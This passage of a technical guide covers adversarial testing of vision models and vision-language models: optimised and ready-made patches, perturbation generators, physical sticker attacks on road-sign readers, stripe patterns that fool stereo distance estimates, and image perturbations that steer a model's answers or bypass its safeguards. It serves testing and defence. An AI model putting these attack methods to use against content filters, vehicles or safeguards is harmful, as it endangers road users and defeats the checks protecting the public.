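| PaliGemma 3B | 22 billion | 96.5% | 91.4% | 32.0% |
| ResNet50 | 1.2 million | 99.6% | 99.6% | 47.5% |

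SwinV2-L withstood the circles better than DINOv2-G but failed on nearly half of the pictures with hexagons. A marketplace that had tested only circles would have picked the wrong model. People could still read the hexagon pictures. The six whom the team tested got over 93% right on an easier task with ten classes.

The most damaging single attack on each of the 36 models was a geometric mask, and models from the same family tended to share the same worst mask. Zimmerli and colleagues point out that this helps an attacker who knows only a hidden model's family, because the mask that works best on one member will probably work well on the others. A tester can also use this pattern by starting with the mask that did the most damage to other models in the family.

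Opacity can change the ranking too, so testing at a single opacity isn't enough to rank two models. Two CLIP models of the same size, ViT-L-14, were trained on different datasets, one on 2 billion pictures from DFN-2B and the other on 400 million from MetaCLIP-400M. At opacity 50, the circle mask fooled the DFN-2B version 15.0% of the time and the MetaCLIP version 23.2% of the time. At opacity 140, the order reversed, with the DFN-2B version fooled 87.7% of the time and the MetaCLIP version 83.0%. Zimmerli's team suggests that the quality filter behind DFN-2B may have discarded pictures of partly hidden objects, which would leave the model with few such examples to learn from. This explanation is plausible but untested.

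The comparison also helps to settle which dataset the earlier results came from. Jabary and colleagues say they ran the experiment with opacities up to 66% on 5,000 ImageNette pictures, but Jabary's thesis gives the same figures and names ImageNet as the source. Every figure is a multiple of 0.2, which is what 500 pictures would produce. ViT-H-14 lost 48.2 points of accuracy under circles at opacity 110 and 70.8 at opacity 140. If it started at 81.3%, the accuracy Zimmerli's team measured on ImageNet for what seems to be the same model or a closely related one, those losses correspond to attack success rates of about 59% and 87%. Zimmerli's team measured 59.6% and 86.8%. This agreement between two separate tests of the same mask is reassuring, and it suggests that the thesis is right about the dataset.

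### More data or larger models?

Zimmerli and colleagues fitted a line relating each model's average attack success rate (ASR, in percent) to the number of images in its training set:

ASR = −3.16 · log10(images) + 55.53

For 1.2 million images, the logarithm is about 6.08, so the line gives 55.53 − 19.21, or about 36%. For 22 billion images, the logarithm is about 10.34, and the line gives about 23%. A training set roughly 18,000 times larger therefore corresponds to a fall of about 13.5 percentage points, or a little over 3 points for each tenfold increase.

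Individual models lie far from this line. Among those trained on 1.2 million images, the average attack success rate ranged from 22.0% for Swin-L to 65.8% for ViT-MAE. That gap is much wider than the one the line predicts between the smallest and largest datasets. Part of the spread comes from how the team tested the models. ViT-MAE wasn't designed as a classifier, so the team trained a single extra layer on top. Even on unaltered pictures, it was right only 52.3% of the time.

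The line also can't show that more data causes the improvement, because developers who collect more images usually train larger models on them. In this sample the correlation between dataset size and model size was 0.59, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Even if only model size made models more robust, a line fitted to dataset size alone would still show improvement with more data.

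To separate the two, the team fitted both at once, with model size measured by the number of parameters, the values that training sets:

ASR = −0.46 · log10(images) − 12.53 · log10(parameters) + 137.67

In this fit, a tenfold increase in data lowers the rate by 0.46 points, and a tenfold increase in parameters lowers it by about 12.5. Going from 1.2 million to 22 billion images at a fixed model size would lower the rate by about 2 points, compared with 13.5 in the other fit. The two fits are consistent if models in this sample with ten times the data had about 1.6 times as many parameters on average. At 12.5 points per tenfold increase in parameters, that size difference would account for the 2.7-point gap between the two fits' estimates for a tenfold increase in data, 3.16 and 0.46.

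The DINOv2 family supports the estimate for model size. Its four models share the same 142 million training images, but the largest has 50 times as many parameters as the smallest. The average attack success rate falls from 32.6% for the smallest model to 10.3% for the largest, or about 13 percentage points per tenfold increase in parameters.

The estimate for data looks too low, though. Two MetaCLIP models with the same design differ mainly in the number of training images, 400 million versus 2.5 billion. The two-variable formula predicts a difference of about 0.4 points between them, but the measured difference was 2.8. Two versions of another model, BEiTv2, differ in whether they had an extra round of training on a larger set of labelled images. The formula predicts a difference of half a point, but the measured difference was 5.3.

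The quality of the data may explain the discrepancy. Most very large datasets consist of pictures collected from the web by a program, with little checking. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted separate lines for web-collected and other datasets, both fell by about 4.4 points per tenfold increase, but the web-collected line was 6 to 7 points higher throughout. Mixing the two kinds hides some of the benefit of having more images, because the larger sets also tend to be less carefully chosen. The separate lines don't correct for model size, so 4.4 is probably too high as well. The true value could lie anywhere between 0.46 and 4.4, and it may differ from one kind of attack to another. The fall was steepest for ImageNet-R, perhaps because huge web collections already contain many paintings and sketches, which don't help a model recognize images under a grid of hexagons.

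The team published no error bars for these fits, and the 36 models come from only a handful of families, so they provide fewer than 36 independent observations. The evidence that larger models resist these attacks better is reasonably good, because the pattern appears both across the sample and within a family, but the evidence about data is much weaker.

Neither formula can replace testing the model itself. PaliGemma 3B has the most parameters and training images in the comparison, and the two-variable fit predicts an average of about 14% for it. The measured average was 32.0%, although PaliGemma too had only a single added layer trained to classify. For SwinV2-L, the fit predicts about 30%, but the measured average was 16.8%. Errors of 13 to 18 points are larger than most of the differences a developer would want to detect. The newest models in the comparison also date from early 2025,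 so a developer has to test anything released since then directly with the masks.

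## Optimised patches and trained generators

A region optimiser fits its pattern to the model, so it comes closer than a fixed overlay to what a determined attacker could do with the same pixels.

### Optimising a patch

A region optimiser builds the altered image x' from the original x with this formula:

x' = (1 − M) ⊙ x + M ⊙ p

This is the blending formula for overlays at full opacity, with the mask M marking the chosen region and p, the computed content of the adversarial patch, replacing the single colour. The program starts with a grey or random p and repeats four steps:

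1. It pastes p into a picture and runs the model on the result.
2. It computes the loss, which is low when the model gives the answer the attacker wants.
3. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each colour value in p.
4. It moves each value a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and clips anything outside the range 0 to 255.

An attacker who accepts any wrong label instead raises the loss for the correct label, as in the fast gradient sign method. In both cases, the gradient with respect to p is the gradient with respect to the whole image multiplied by M, so it is zero outside the chosen region.

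This rule limits the area of the change instead of how much each pixel can change. A 50 by 50 pixel patch covers about 5% of a 224 by 224 pixel picture. Under a pixel bound of ε = 8, each colour value can take at most 17 settings, but inside the patch it can take all 256. People notice such a patch at once, so it is acceptable only under the content rule.

### Averaging over angle, size and light

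A patch optimised on one photograph may fail on the next, or when the angle, distance or light changes. The usual remedy is expectation over transformation, which minimises the average loss over many pictures and many random changes to the patch. Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022), in *ImageNet-Patch*, use a version that amounts to this:

minimise over p: E_A [ L(x₁ ⊕ A·p, t) + … + L(x_J ⊕ A·p, t) ]

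Here x₁ to x_J are the training pictures, t is the answer the attacker wants, and ⊕ means pasting through the mask. A is a random transformation, and E_A is the average over many draws of it. In one round, the program might rotate the patch by 12 degrees, shrink it to 70% of full size and dim it by a fifth. It then moves the mask to match and computes the gradient through the whole chain.

Averaging over views can change which patch optimisation favours. Suppose a camera is equally likely to see a sign from any of five views. One patch always works from the front but never from the other four, while another works 60% of the time from all five. Optimising on the front view alone favours the first patch, although it works only 20% of the time overall.

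The loss for printed patches often also includes a non-printability score, which penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce, and total variation, which penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, compared these components by placing patches in 3D reconstructions of real objects and viewing them from many positions. Without averaging over transformations, the patches hardly ever worked once the camera moved. Averaging over a wide range helped a great deal, but widening the range further added little.

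Nearly all of the gain came from averaging over geometric changes such as perspective, rotation and scaling. Averaging only over blur, noise and compression left success close to zero at most angles and distances, and the printing and smoothness terms made little difference. Yuan and Zhang did not vary the lighting when they tested the patches, so their results can't show how much averaging over brightness adds.

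### How the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox uses a mask

Testers rarely need to write this loop. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source Python library, lists many ready-made attacks on the reference page for its *art.attacks.evasion* module. To make a patch, the tester gives the program a model and calls the "generate" function with the pictures, the labels and an optional mask. The function returns the patch and a mask of the patch.

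The patch attack takes a mask with a true or false value for each pixel, where "true" means that the patch's centre may fall there. Suppose a sign is 60 pixels wide and the patch 50. If the tester marks the whole sign as true, the patch can extend 25 pixels past the edge and cover road or sky, which the assumed attacker can't alter. To keep an upright patch on the sign, the tester has to shrink the true area to a strip 10 pixels wide. A patch turned by 22.5 degrees is about 65 pixels across and doesn't fit at all.

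Other attacks in the same library use the mask differently. GRAPHITE, which computes perturbations for printing as stickers, leaves pixels unchanged where the mask is zero, as in the formula above. Under either convention, subtracting the original picture from the altered one shows whether anything outside the intended region has changed.

By default, the PyTorch version of the patch attack rotates the patch by up to 22.5 degrees and varies its scale from 0.1 to 1.0, but does not apply perspective distortion. It lists no brightness setting. Given Yuan and Zhang's results, a tester who wants to imitate a sticker seen from a passing car should turn perspective distortion on.

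### Ready-made patches

Optimising a patch for every model takes time, so Pintor and colleagues made ten patches in advance and published them for anyone to paste into test pictures. Each patch is designed to make a model answer with one class, such as "banana", "sock" or "electric guitar". The team optimised the patches on 20 photographs against three surrogate models at once (AlexNet, ResNet18 and SqueezeNet), because a patch that fools several models is more likely to transfer to others. They randomly shifted each patch and rotated it by up to 22.5 degrees, but didn't vary its size or the lighting.

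Each patch took about 300,000 gradient computations to make, over 5,000 rounds with 20 photographs and three models. A tester who reuses the patches doesn't have to repeat them. The team pasted each of the ten patches into the same 5,000 ImageNet pictures, so a new model only has to label the resulting 50,000 images. They tested 127 models this way and report 15 in detail, five of which are shown in the table.

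| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy with a patch | Labelled as the patch's target |
|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet, used to make the patches | 58.0% | 9.4% | 61.0% |
| GoogLeNet, ordinary training | 69.7% | 46.9% | 9.0% |
| MobileNet, ordinary training | 73.7% | 54.1% | 1.7% |
| A ResNet-50 trained on adversarial images | 62.5% | 49.5% | 0.5% |
| A model trained on far more pictures | 83.8% | 77.4% | 0.8% |

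Pintor and colleagues call the last column the success rate, but it differs from the attack success rate defined earlier because it counts only one particular wrong answer and includes pictures the model already got wrong. GoogLeNet lost 22.8 of its 69.7 points of accuracy, so its attack success rate was at least 33%, even though it gave the intended answer only 9% of the time. A marketplace that took the 9% as its risk would badly underestimate it, because a seller of banned knives can get past the filter with any harmless label, such as banana or sock.

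Any square covering 5% of a picture can hide something important, so some of the lost accuracy may not be due to optimisation. The team therefore also tested random patches. Accuracy under random patches closely followed ordinary accuracy, while optimised patches reduced accuracy more and weakened that relationship. Models trained on adversarial images kept more of their accuracy than the overall trend predicted, even though their training used a different kind of attack. A tester should include random patches of the same size as a control.

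Ready-made patches, like a fixed set of overlays, give only a lower bound on the failures an adaptive attacker could cause, because that attacker can also optimise a new patch against the target model. The gap between SqueezeNet and GoogLeNet suggests how much better the attacker might do with access to the target's gradients. Pintor and colleagues call their evaluation approximate for this reason, and suggest using the patches as a starting point for further optimisation. A high failure rate on these patches is enough to fail a model, but a low rate is only weak evidence that the model is robust.

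### Networks that produce perturbations

During training, the generator receives a picture and outputs a perturbation, and a surrogate model processes the altered picture. The training program then adjusts the generator's weights, rather than the picture, so that the perturbations disrupt the surrogate more. After training on many pictures, the generator has learned a general way of producing perturbations and needs only one pass for each new picture.

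Aich, Ta and colleagues applied this to scenes with several objects in *GAMA* (2022). They trained the generator to push the surrogate's internal description of the altered picture away from its description of the original. They also used CLIP to find a caption that fitted the picture badly, such as "car and bicycle" for a sofa and a bottle, and pulled the altered picture's description towards that caption. Because CLIP had learned from about 400 million captioned pictures, they expected perturbations shaped by it to depend less on the quirks of one surrogate.

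The perturbations transferred well. A generator trained against a VGG19 surrogate reduced the average accuracy of six ImageNet classifiers from 73.8% to 19.6%, while the older generator from *Generative Adversarial Perturbations* reduced it to 51.0%. The result depended on how closely the target resembled the surrogate. Accuracy fell to about 3% for the two VGG models but only to 34% for ResNet152.

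Simple processing also restored some of the lost accuracy. In another test, ResNet152 classified 21.6% of the altered pictures correctly, and 49.7% after a filter replaced each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood. A ResNet50 trained on adversarial images lost almost no accuracy.

GAMA alters the whole image, changing each pixel value by at most 10 on the scale from 0 to 255. A tester who wants to confine the changes to one region should apply the mask during training as well as afterwards. Otherwise the generator will probably learn to rely on changes to pixels that the mask later restores.

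### Pictures made from a text prompt

*Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent method that needs no original photograph. It starts from a prompt such as "Realistic image of boat, specifically, canoe" and produces a picture that should look like a canoe to people but not to models. A diffusion model makes the picture by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each step, guided by the prompt. During the later steps, the program slightly alters the unfinished picture so that a surrogate will misclassify the result.

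A surrogate can't reliably classify a half-finished, noisy picture, so Hu and colleagues make a rough prediction of the finished picture, using up to four large steps, and compute the gradient from that. With one surrogate, this raised the average success rate from 43.3% to 60.1% and the time per picture from 4.5 to 7.9 seconds. The program also completes an ordinary version of each picture, which serves as the missing original, and keeps the adversarial version close to it. An attack counts only if the target model classifies the ordinary version correctly.

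The method has a guidance mask, which sets where the prompt applies. At each step the diffusion model makes two estimates of the noise, one with the prompt and one without, and the program mixes them:

noise estimate = (1 − M) · (estimate without the prompt) + M · (estimate with the prompt)

When M is high in the middle of the picture and low at the edges, the prompt produces a canoe in the middle and leaves the background freer to vary. Removing the prompt's influence at the edges raised the success rate from 48.3% to 52.3% when the team allowed only small departures from the ordinary version, but made no difference with a looser limit. This mask doesn't stop any pixel from changing, so it can't restrict an attack to the face of a road sign.

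### Cost, transfer and legibility

Hu and colleagues also timed direct optimisation with MI-FGSM, an iterative version of the fast gradient sign method. In their fairest test, mistaking a great white shark for a tiger shark doesn't count as a successful attack, because both are sharks. The last two rows of the table use that test, with a ResNet50 surrogate. Rows from different papers aren't directly comparable because the target models and limits differ.

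| Method | Computation per picture | Effect on other models | What a person sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made patch (Pintor and colleagues) | One paste, after about 300,000 gradient computations per patch | GoogLeNet's accuracy fell from 69.7% to 46.9% | A bright square, with the rest untouched |
| Trained generator (Aich and colleagues) | One pass, after training | Average accuracy of six models fell from 73.8% to 19.6% | Faint noise everywhere |
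| Direct optimisation, MI-FGSM (Hu and colleagues) | 1.4 seconds | 22.8% average success | Noise, with an LPIPS of 0.198 |
| Prompt-based method (Hu and colleagues) | 7.3 seconds | 47.9% average success | A natural-looking picture, with an LPIPS of 0.033 |

On this test, the slower method roughly doubled the success rate and kept the picture much closer to the ordinary version, as its lower LPIPS indicates. But the six target models include the surrogate, so the averages don't measure transfer alone.

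The prompt-based method doesn't always have the highest success rate, although Hu and colleagues claim at least a 1.19-fold advantage in average success in every setting. When they combined MI-FGSM with random warping of the picture, a common way to improve transfer, it succeeded 63.7% of the time on the same test, compared with 57.4% for the prompt-based method. It was also quicker, at 3.0 seconds compared with 10.7. However, its pictures looked much worse, with an LPIPS of 0.207, and the prompt-based method may overtake it under the looser limits that Hu and colleagues also tried.

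Similarity scores don't show whether a person would still recognise the object. In one of the adversarial pictures, the fog around a castle looks natural but could also hide it. For a release test, people should check that a sample of generated pictures still shows the right content, as they would for heavy overlays.

Most testers can sensibly start with ready-made patches, which take almost no effort to use, and then optimise a patch directly against any model they don't fool. A generator is worth training only when the tester has to alter a very large number of pictures. The prompt-based method is better suited to finding failures on scenes that the test set lacks.

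### What happens to a patch in a real scene

All the results so far come from image files. Photographing a printed patch from thousands of positions on a live road would be slow and dangerous, so Yuan and Zhang simulate the process. They photograph a real scene from several sides and reconstruct it with Gaussian splatting, which represents the scene as a cloud of small coloured blobs that a program can draw from any viewpoint. Then they optimise a patch from a single view, attach it to the object's surface in the reconstruction and move a virtual camera around it. This produces a map of the angles and distances at which the patch works.

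To check the reconstruction, they printed patches and stuck them on seven objects: three road signs, a laptop, a book, an envelope and a binder. They took about 305 photographs of each object and compared the printed patch's success rate with the rate in reconstructed views from the same positions, and with the rate from the usual shortcut, in which a program distorts a flat patch and pastes it into a clean picture.

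| Distance and viewing angle | Printed patch | Reconstructed scene | Pasted patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m, under 15° | 62.6% | 58.6% | 50.0% |
| Under 1 m, 15° to 45° | 30.2% | 31.7% | 57.7% |
| Under 1 m, 45° or more | 0.2% | 0.0% | 59.9% |
| 1 to 3 m, 45° or more | 66.9% | 61.6% | 55.6% |
| 3 m or more, under 15° | 24.7% | 42.2% | 13.9% |
| All positions | 45.3% | 46.0% | 51.7% |

At close range and a steep angle, the printed patch almost never worked, but the pasted version succeeded more often than not, probably because it keeps too much of its front-facing appearance. Beyond 3 metres, pasting made the patch look weaker than it was. A tester who relies on pasted patches can therefore overestimate some risks and underestimate others.

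Yuan and Zhang report 99.3% agreement between the reconstruction and the photographs. This overstates how closely the two match, because it compares only the overall averages, 46.0% and 45.3%, so errors in opposite directions cancel. Beyond 3 metres, the reconstruction overestimated success by about 15 to 17 points. Yuan and Zhang acknowledge this and concentrate on nearer views in the rest of the paper. But a car has to recognise a stop sign from much further away than 3 metres, so the check gives little direct support for conclusions about driving.

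Patches can also work at steep angles. Between 1 and 3 metres, the printed patches worked slightly more often at 45 degrees or more than from the front (66.9% against 60.7%). The paper doesn't explain the difference, but the two groups may contain different mixtures of objects. All these figures are for a white-box attack, because the team made and tested the patches with the same classifier.

They then used the method on 59 scenes of everyday objects and 28 driving scenes with road signs, with 2,457 views of each. The patches usually worked most often near the view used for optimisation, and less often as the camera turned, moved away or shifted the object towards the edge of the picture. Rolling the camera mattered less, because the patch stayed about the same size and shape. Larger patches worked more often but still failed at unfavourable distances and angles. In the driving scenes, the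 success rate often fell more steeply on one side than the other, because a car passes a roadside sign along one path.

The experiments leave out weather, shadows, motion blur and print defects. They cover only colour cameras, although some vehicles also carry radar or laser sensors. The map is still more useful to a release team than a single percentage, because a patch that works along the whole approach to a sign is much more dangerous to a moving car than one that works only within 2 metres.

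### Attacks on object detectors

The driving scenes tested object detectors, which can fail in more ways than a classifier. They can miss an object, mislabel it, draw its box in the wrong place or report something that isn't there. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier studies used datasets and measures too different for a fair comparison. Their benchmark scores location errors and labelling errors separately. It covers only digital attacks without patches, so it can't show how well a sticker would work on a road.

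Winter and colleagues found that recent attacks transferred poorly to transformer-based detectors such as DINO (a different model from the DINOv2 classifiers tested with overlays), but this isn't true of every attack and every transformer. In Aich and colleagues' experiments, a generator trained against VGG19 reduced the accuracy score of DETR, an earlier transformer detector, from 0.607 to 0.117 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score of Faster R-CNN, an older convolutional detector, fell less, from 0.582 to 0.234.

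The difference may come from the newer detector or from the choice of attacks. Either way, a transformer detector isn't necessarily safe because images made for other models fail against it. A strong enough attack that uses the detector's own gradients might still succeed.

The benchmark also compared ways of training a detector to resist attacks. The most effective was training on a mixture of strong attacks with different aims, rather than on any single attack. A test set with only one kind of attack could easily miss the weaknesses that such a mixture is meant to remove.

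### Stripes that change the measured distance

Patterns can cause problems for vehicles on the road without being optimised. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes a weakness in stereo cameras, which estimate distance by comparing two pictures taken side by side. A nearby object shifts further between the two pictures than a distant one. In a simple camera model, the distance is f·b/d, where f is the focal length in pixels, b is the gap between the cameras and d is the shift in pixels.

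With f = 1,000 and b = 0.2 metres, a shift of 10 pixels means the object is 20 metres away. If the object has identical stripes that repeat every 10 pixels, the program may match a stripe in one picture with its neighbour in the other, measure a shift of 20 pixels and calculate a distance of 10 metres. The program can't determine which match is right from the stripes alone.

The researchers, led by Sara Rampazzi, projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The perception system of the autonomous vehicle under test underestimated the distance to part of that vehicle by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. They found the same weakness in several sensors, algorithms and AI models, and ordinary objects such as a striped fence can also cause the error. The university's account gives no success rates, so it shows that the failure is possible but not how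 often it happens.

Their defences address the cause. For conventional algorithms, they changed the software to detect repeated patterns and avoid choosing a wrong match. For AI models, they altered the models instead of adding more striped pictures to the training data. A test that only counts wrong labels would miss this failure, because the system may identify the vehicle correctly and still misjudge its distance. Tests of driving systems should therefore also measure errors in distance.

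### Commercial traffic-sign recognition

Attacks that work on research models don't reliably work on the systems in cars on sale. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that printed adversarial signs consistently fooled one commercial system in real driving conditions. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested published attacks on a range of commercial systems. Some attacks succeeded every time against particular functions, but they didn't generalise, and overall success was much lower than the earlier research suggested. The two findings are compatible, since an attack that consistently fools one system may still fail on others.

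Wang and colleagues identify spatial memorisation as one likely reason. Many commercial systems remember a detected sign until the car has passed the sign's position. An attacker therefore has to prevent every detection along the approach to hide a real sign, but may need only one detection to make a false sign appear.

Suppose the camera takes 20 pictures on the approach, the system accepts a sign after a single detection, and an attack's success on each picture is independent of the others. A hiding attack that works on 90% of pictures has a 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, chance of working on all 20. An attack that makes a false sign appear in only 10% of pictures has a 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, chance of succeeding at least once. Successive pictures are very similar and a system may require several detections, so the real difference could be smaller, but the per-picture rates would still overstate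 the hiding attack's effectiveness relative to the false-sign attack's.

Wang and colleagues found that whole-system success rates for the two kinds of attack could differ by more than 93 percentage points. The usual per-model success rates could be wrong by about 50 points. A developer of a sign reader should therefore count how many signs the complete system misses or invents on each approach, and use the per-image rate only to diagnose the model.

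## Testing models that answer in words

A sign reader chooses from a fixed list, so a program can mark its answers. A vision-language model takes a picture and a question and replies in free text, such as "a red traffic light above an empty street". Testers can alter the pictures with the same overlays, patches and perturbations, but they need another way to mark the answers. They also need to know which component failed, because the developer may not have made it.

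### From pixels to tokens

Google's open-weight model PaliGemma 2 has a typical design, which NVIDIA describes. An image encoder, SigLIP, turns the picture into lists of numbers. A projection then converts these into the format that the text model, Gemma 2, uses for tokens, which are words and word fragments. PaliGemma 2 joins the image tokens to the tokens of the user's question, and Gemma 2 generates the answer from the combined sequence, one token at a time.

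An encoder of this kind cuts the picture into small squares and produces a list of numbers for each. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into squares of 14 by 14, gives 256 lists. In the simplest design, the projection is a single matrix multiplication:

t = W·z + b

Here z is the encoder's list for one square, t is the resulting image token, and W and b are learned during training. If a perturbation changes z by Δ, the token changes by W·Δ. The text model receives only the tokens, so it can't check its description against the pixels.

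### One encoder in many products

Training an image encoder is expensive, and many developers start from a published one. According to *X-Transfer Attacks* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025), LLaVA, BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4 all combine a CLIP image encoder with a language model. An attacker can use the same published encoder as a surrogate without knowing anything about the product built on top.

Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues, in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, a paper from a 2025 workshop of the computer-vision conference CVPR, tested how much damage this does. Their program ignores the later task and pushes the encoder's description of the altered picture, z', away from its description of the original, z:

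minimise cos(z' − μ, z − μ)

The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction, and μ is the average description over a sample of pictures. The team kept the changes small, with a typical (root-mean-square) change of about 2.6 per colour value on a scale from 0 to 255.

With the smallest DINOv2 encoder, a perturbation that wasn't designed for any particular task cut classification accuracy from 96.3% to 0.1%. It also cut the score for segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel, from 81.4 to 11.6. A perturbation designed for segmentation lowered that score only slightly further, to 9.2, and left classification accuracy at 40.6%.

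The team then attacked SigLIP inside PaliGemma, the predecessor of PaliGemma 2, without running the much larger text model. The caption score in the table is CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption's wording matches human-written captions.

| Typical change per colour value | Caption score | Yes/no questions | Number questions | Other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 131.4 | 95.9% | 72.5% | 76.9% |
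| 1.4 | 33.0 | 83.4% | 50.6% | 53.4% |
| 2.6 | 16.4 | 76.0% | 38.7% | 41.6% |
| 4.5 | 3.6 | 67.5% | 25.6% | 28.5% |

Yes/no questions make the model look more robust than it is, because a guess is right about half the time. A tester should mostly ask questions whose answers are hard to guess.

Many developers adapt a public encoder before using it, and the amount of retraining affects how well attacks made with the public version still work. Pulfer and colleagues retrained three encoders to classify ImageNet pictures, then tested them on pictures altered using the original public versions. With LoRA, which keeps the original weights and trains small additional matrices, accuracy on the altered pictures was only 10.4% to 15.6%, compared with 84.5% to 92.4% after full retraining. Light adaptation therefore left the weakness in place. The higher accuracy after full retraining shows only that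 the pictures altered using the public versions transferred badly.

Transfer between different encoders was weak and irregular in these experiments. Huang and colleagues achieved much stronger transfer by computing a single perturbation against many CLIP encoders, excluding those used by the tested models, and adding it to every picture. The perturbation changed no colour value by more than 12. At each step, their program favoured the encoders that the perturbation was fooling least. They measured the damage as the share of its original score that a model lost.

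BLIP-2's caption score on a standard set of photographs fell by 18.9% when the team used one surrogate encoder, 44.8% with a pool of 16 and 64.1% with a pool of 64. LLaVA's fell by 9.4%, 21.0% and 29.6%. But on one set of questions, MiniGPT-4 lost 4.0% of its accuracy with the largest pool, less than the 8.7% it lost to an older perturbation.

The two studies are compatible because Pulfer's team used one source encoder at a time, and tested encoders trained in several different ways, while Huang's team combined many encoders of the same general kind. A developer should therefore assume that its product shares the weaknesses of any public encoder it uses with little retraining, and shouldn't count on a different encoder for protection. Anyone who finds such a weakness may need to notify many vendors.

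Huang's team also published its perturbations as X-TransferBench, so testers can try them without running any optimisation. Pulfer's team says its images stop working when resized or flipped, so testers still need to run such images through the complete product.

### A traffic light that means "go"

In January 2026, NVIDIA demonstrated an attack on the whole chain from picture to answer. The picture showed a red traffic light, and the question was always "should I stop or go?" NVIDIA assumed that the attacker had the complete model and the exact question, and could change any pixel but not the text. PaliGemma 2 answered "stop" when shown the original picture.

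A text model gives every possible next token a score, and in this test the program always chose the highest-scoring token. NVIDIA adjusted the pixels step by step to raise the score of "go" relative to "stop". When two scores differ by d, the higher-scoring token is eᵈ times as probable as the other. After four steps, "stop" still led by 13.1 to 11.8, which made it about 3.7 times as probable. After eight steps, "go" led by 13.3 to 9.1. After 20, the model answered "go", which led by 13.7 to 5.6 and was about 3,400 times as probable as "stop".

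The same procedure also made the model answer "eject", which the designer of a driving system is unlikely to have planned for. Its effect depends on the software that receives it. A controller that stops the car unless it receives exactly "go" would handle "eject" safely, but would still act on the false "go".

NVIDIA also optimised a patch on a white square, to imitate a sticker, but thought patches made this way were probably too brittle to work on a real object. The demonstration used only one picture. It shows that an attacker with full access can choose the model's answer, but not how often the attack would work on other pictures or questions.

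A vision-language model can also fail by giving a harmful answer it would otherwise have withheld. Zimmerman (2026), in *FIU researchers reveal how altered images can bypass AI safeguards*, describes tests by Hadi Amini and Md Jueal Mia at Florida International University. When they added small computed perturbations to the pictures they gave BLIP-2, the number of harmful responses nearly doubled.

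The university's article doesn't include the rate of harmful responses before it doubled, and a rise from 5% to 10% would be a different problem from one from 40% to 80%. BLIP-2 also dates from 2023, and the university publicised the result in June 2026. The result is a good reason to test any small open model a business plans to use, but it is weak evidence about current commercial assistants. Since BLIP-2 evidently gave some harmful responses without the perturbation, a tester has to run the unaltered pictures too.

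### What counts as a wrong answer?

Recent studies of commercial models mostly use another language model as the judge. Two examples are *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) and *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026). In both, the attacker alters one picture to make the model describe a different one, the target. The model under test captions both the altered picture and the target, and the judge scores the similarity of the two captions from 0 to 1.

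Jia's team counts a score of at least 0.5 as a success for the attacker, while Nie's team requires more than 0.5. If a judge often gives exactly 0.5, the two rules will produce different success rates from the same answers. Nie's team also recalculated its results with thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9. Raising the threshold can lower the success rate but never increase it, so a published rate means little unless the threshold is reported too.

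Like the published success rate for ready-made patches, this measure leaves out wrong answers that don't match the attacker's target. Some of the answers Nie's team published are hard to classify under any rule. When the team altered a picture of a toy fire engine to resemble geese on water, most models' answers mentioned ducks or geese, but many also described a colourful dock or boat. One answer described a goose in front of a fire-truck-themed play structure. When the target was a marina, Gemma 3's answer described a busy street.

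Whether these answers are failures depends on what the product does with them. If a marketplace blocks any listing whose description mentions a knife, "a goose beside a knife" is a safe answer even though there is no goose. "A busy street" lets the listing through, although it doesn't match the attacker's target. The tester should therefore define failure by the harm an answer allows instead of by its similarity to a target picture.

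Questions with known answers are easier to mark, but the marking can still be wrong. Nie's team tested six commercial models, whose average accuracy fell from 60.7% on unaltered pictures to 16.1% on altered ones. GPT-5.4 fell from 69.6% to 21.9% and Claude 4.6 from 45.2% to 7.4%. GPT-5.4 lost more percentage points (47.7 against 37.8), but Claude lost a larger share of its accuracy (84% against 69%). Claude's 45.2% on unaltered pictures is surprisingly low. The scoring compares each reply with short answers written by people, so it probably marked some correct replies wrong because of their wording.

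### A scoring procedure

A workable procedure for a release test has six steps:

1. Choose the prompts in advance. Include the product's own instructions and several ways in which users would ask the question, and report the results for each.
2. Record the model version and every setting that affects the answer, including how much reasoning the model does before replying.
3. Write the failure rule, with examples of clear failures, clear passes and mixed answers. Say how to count refusals and empty replies.
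4. Run every original and every altered picture the same number of times with each prompt.
5. Have the judge apply the rule to the text of each answer, together with a short written account of what the original shows. Don't show the judge the altered picture, which might fool it as well, or say which answers came from altered pictures.
6. Have people check a sample of the judge's verdicts, without seeing the verdicts first.

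A model's reasoning setting may affect how often an attack succeeds. In one experiment by Nie and colleagues, the attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 64% of the time with no reasoning and 70% of the time with a high reasoning setting. If the test used 100 pictures, as the round percentages suggest, the difference could easily be chance, but the result still gives no reason to expect more reasoning to prevent the attack.

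Testers need to run each altered picture several times because most chat products choose each token partly at random. If a picture produces a wrong answer 30% of the time, a single run will miss the problem 70% of the time, but five runs have about an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of revealing it at least once. The unaltered pictures need the same number of runs because repetition also reveals more ordinary mistakes. If the model errs on 2% of its answers to unaltered pictures, independently in each run, nearly 10% of those pictures will have at least one error in five runs.

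The plan should also specify how many wrong answers make a picture a failure. If a seller can upload the same photograph again, they need only one wrong answer, so one should count as a failure. For a system that answers once and acts on the answer, the average failure rate per run is more informative. Either way, five runs on each of 100 pictures aren't equivalent to 500 independent tests, because errors on the same picture tend to occur together.

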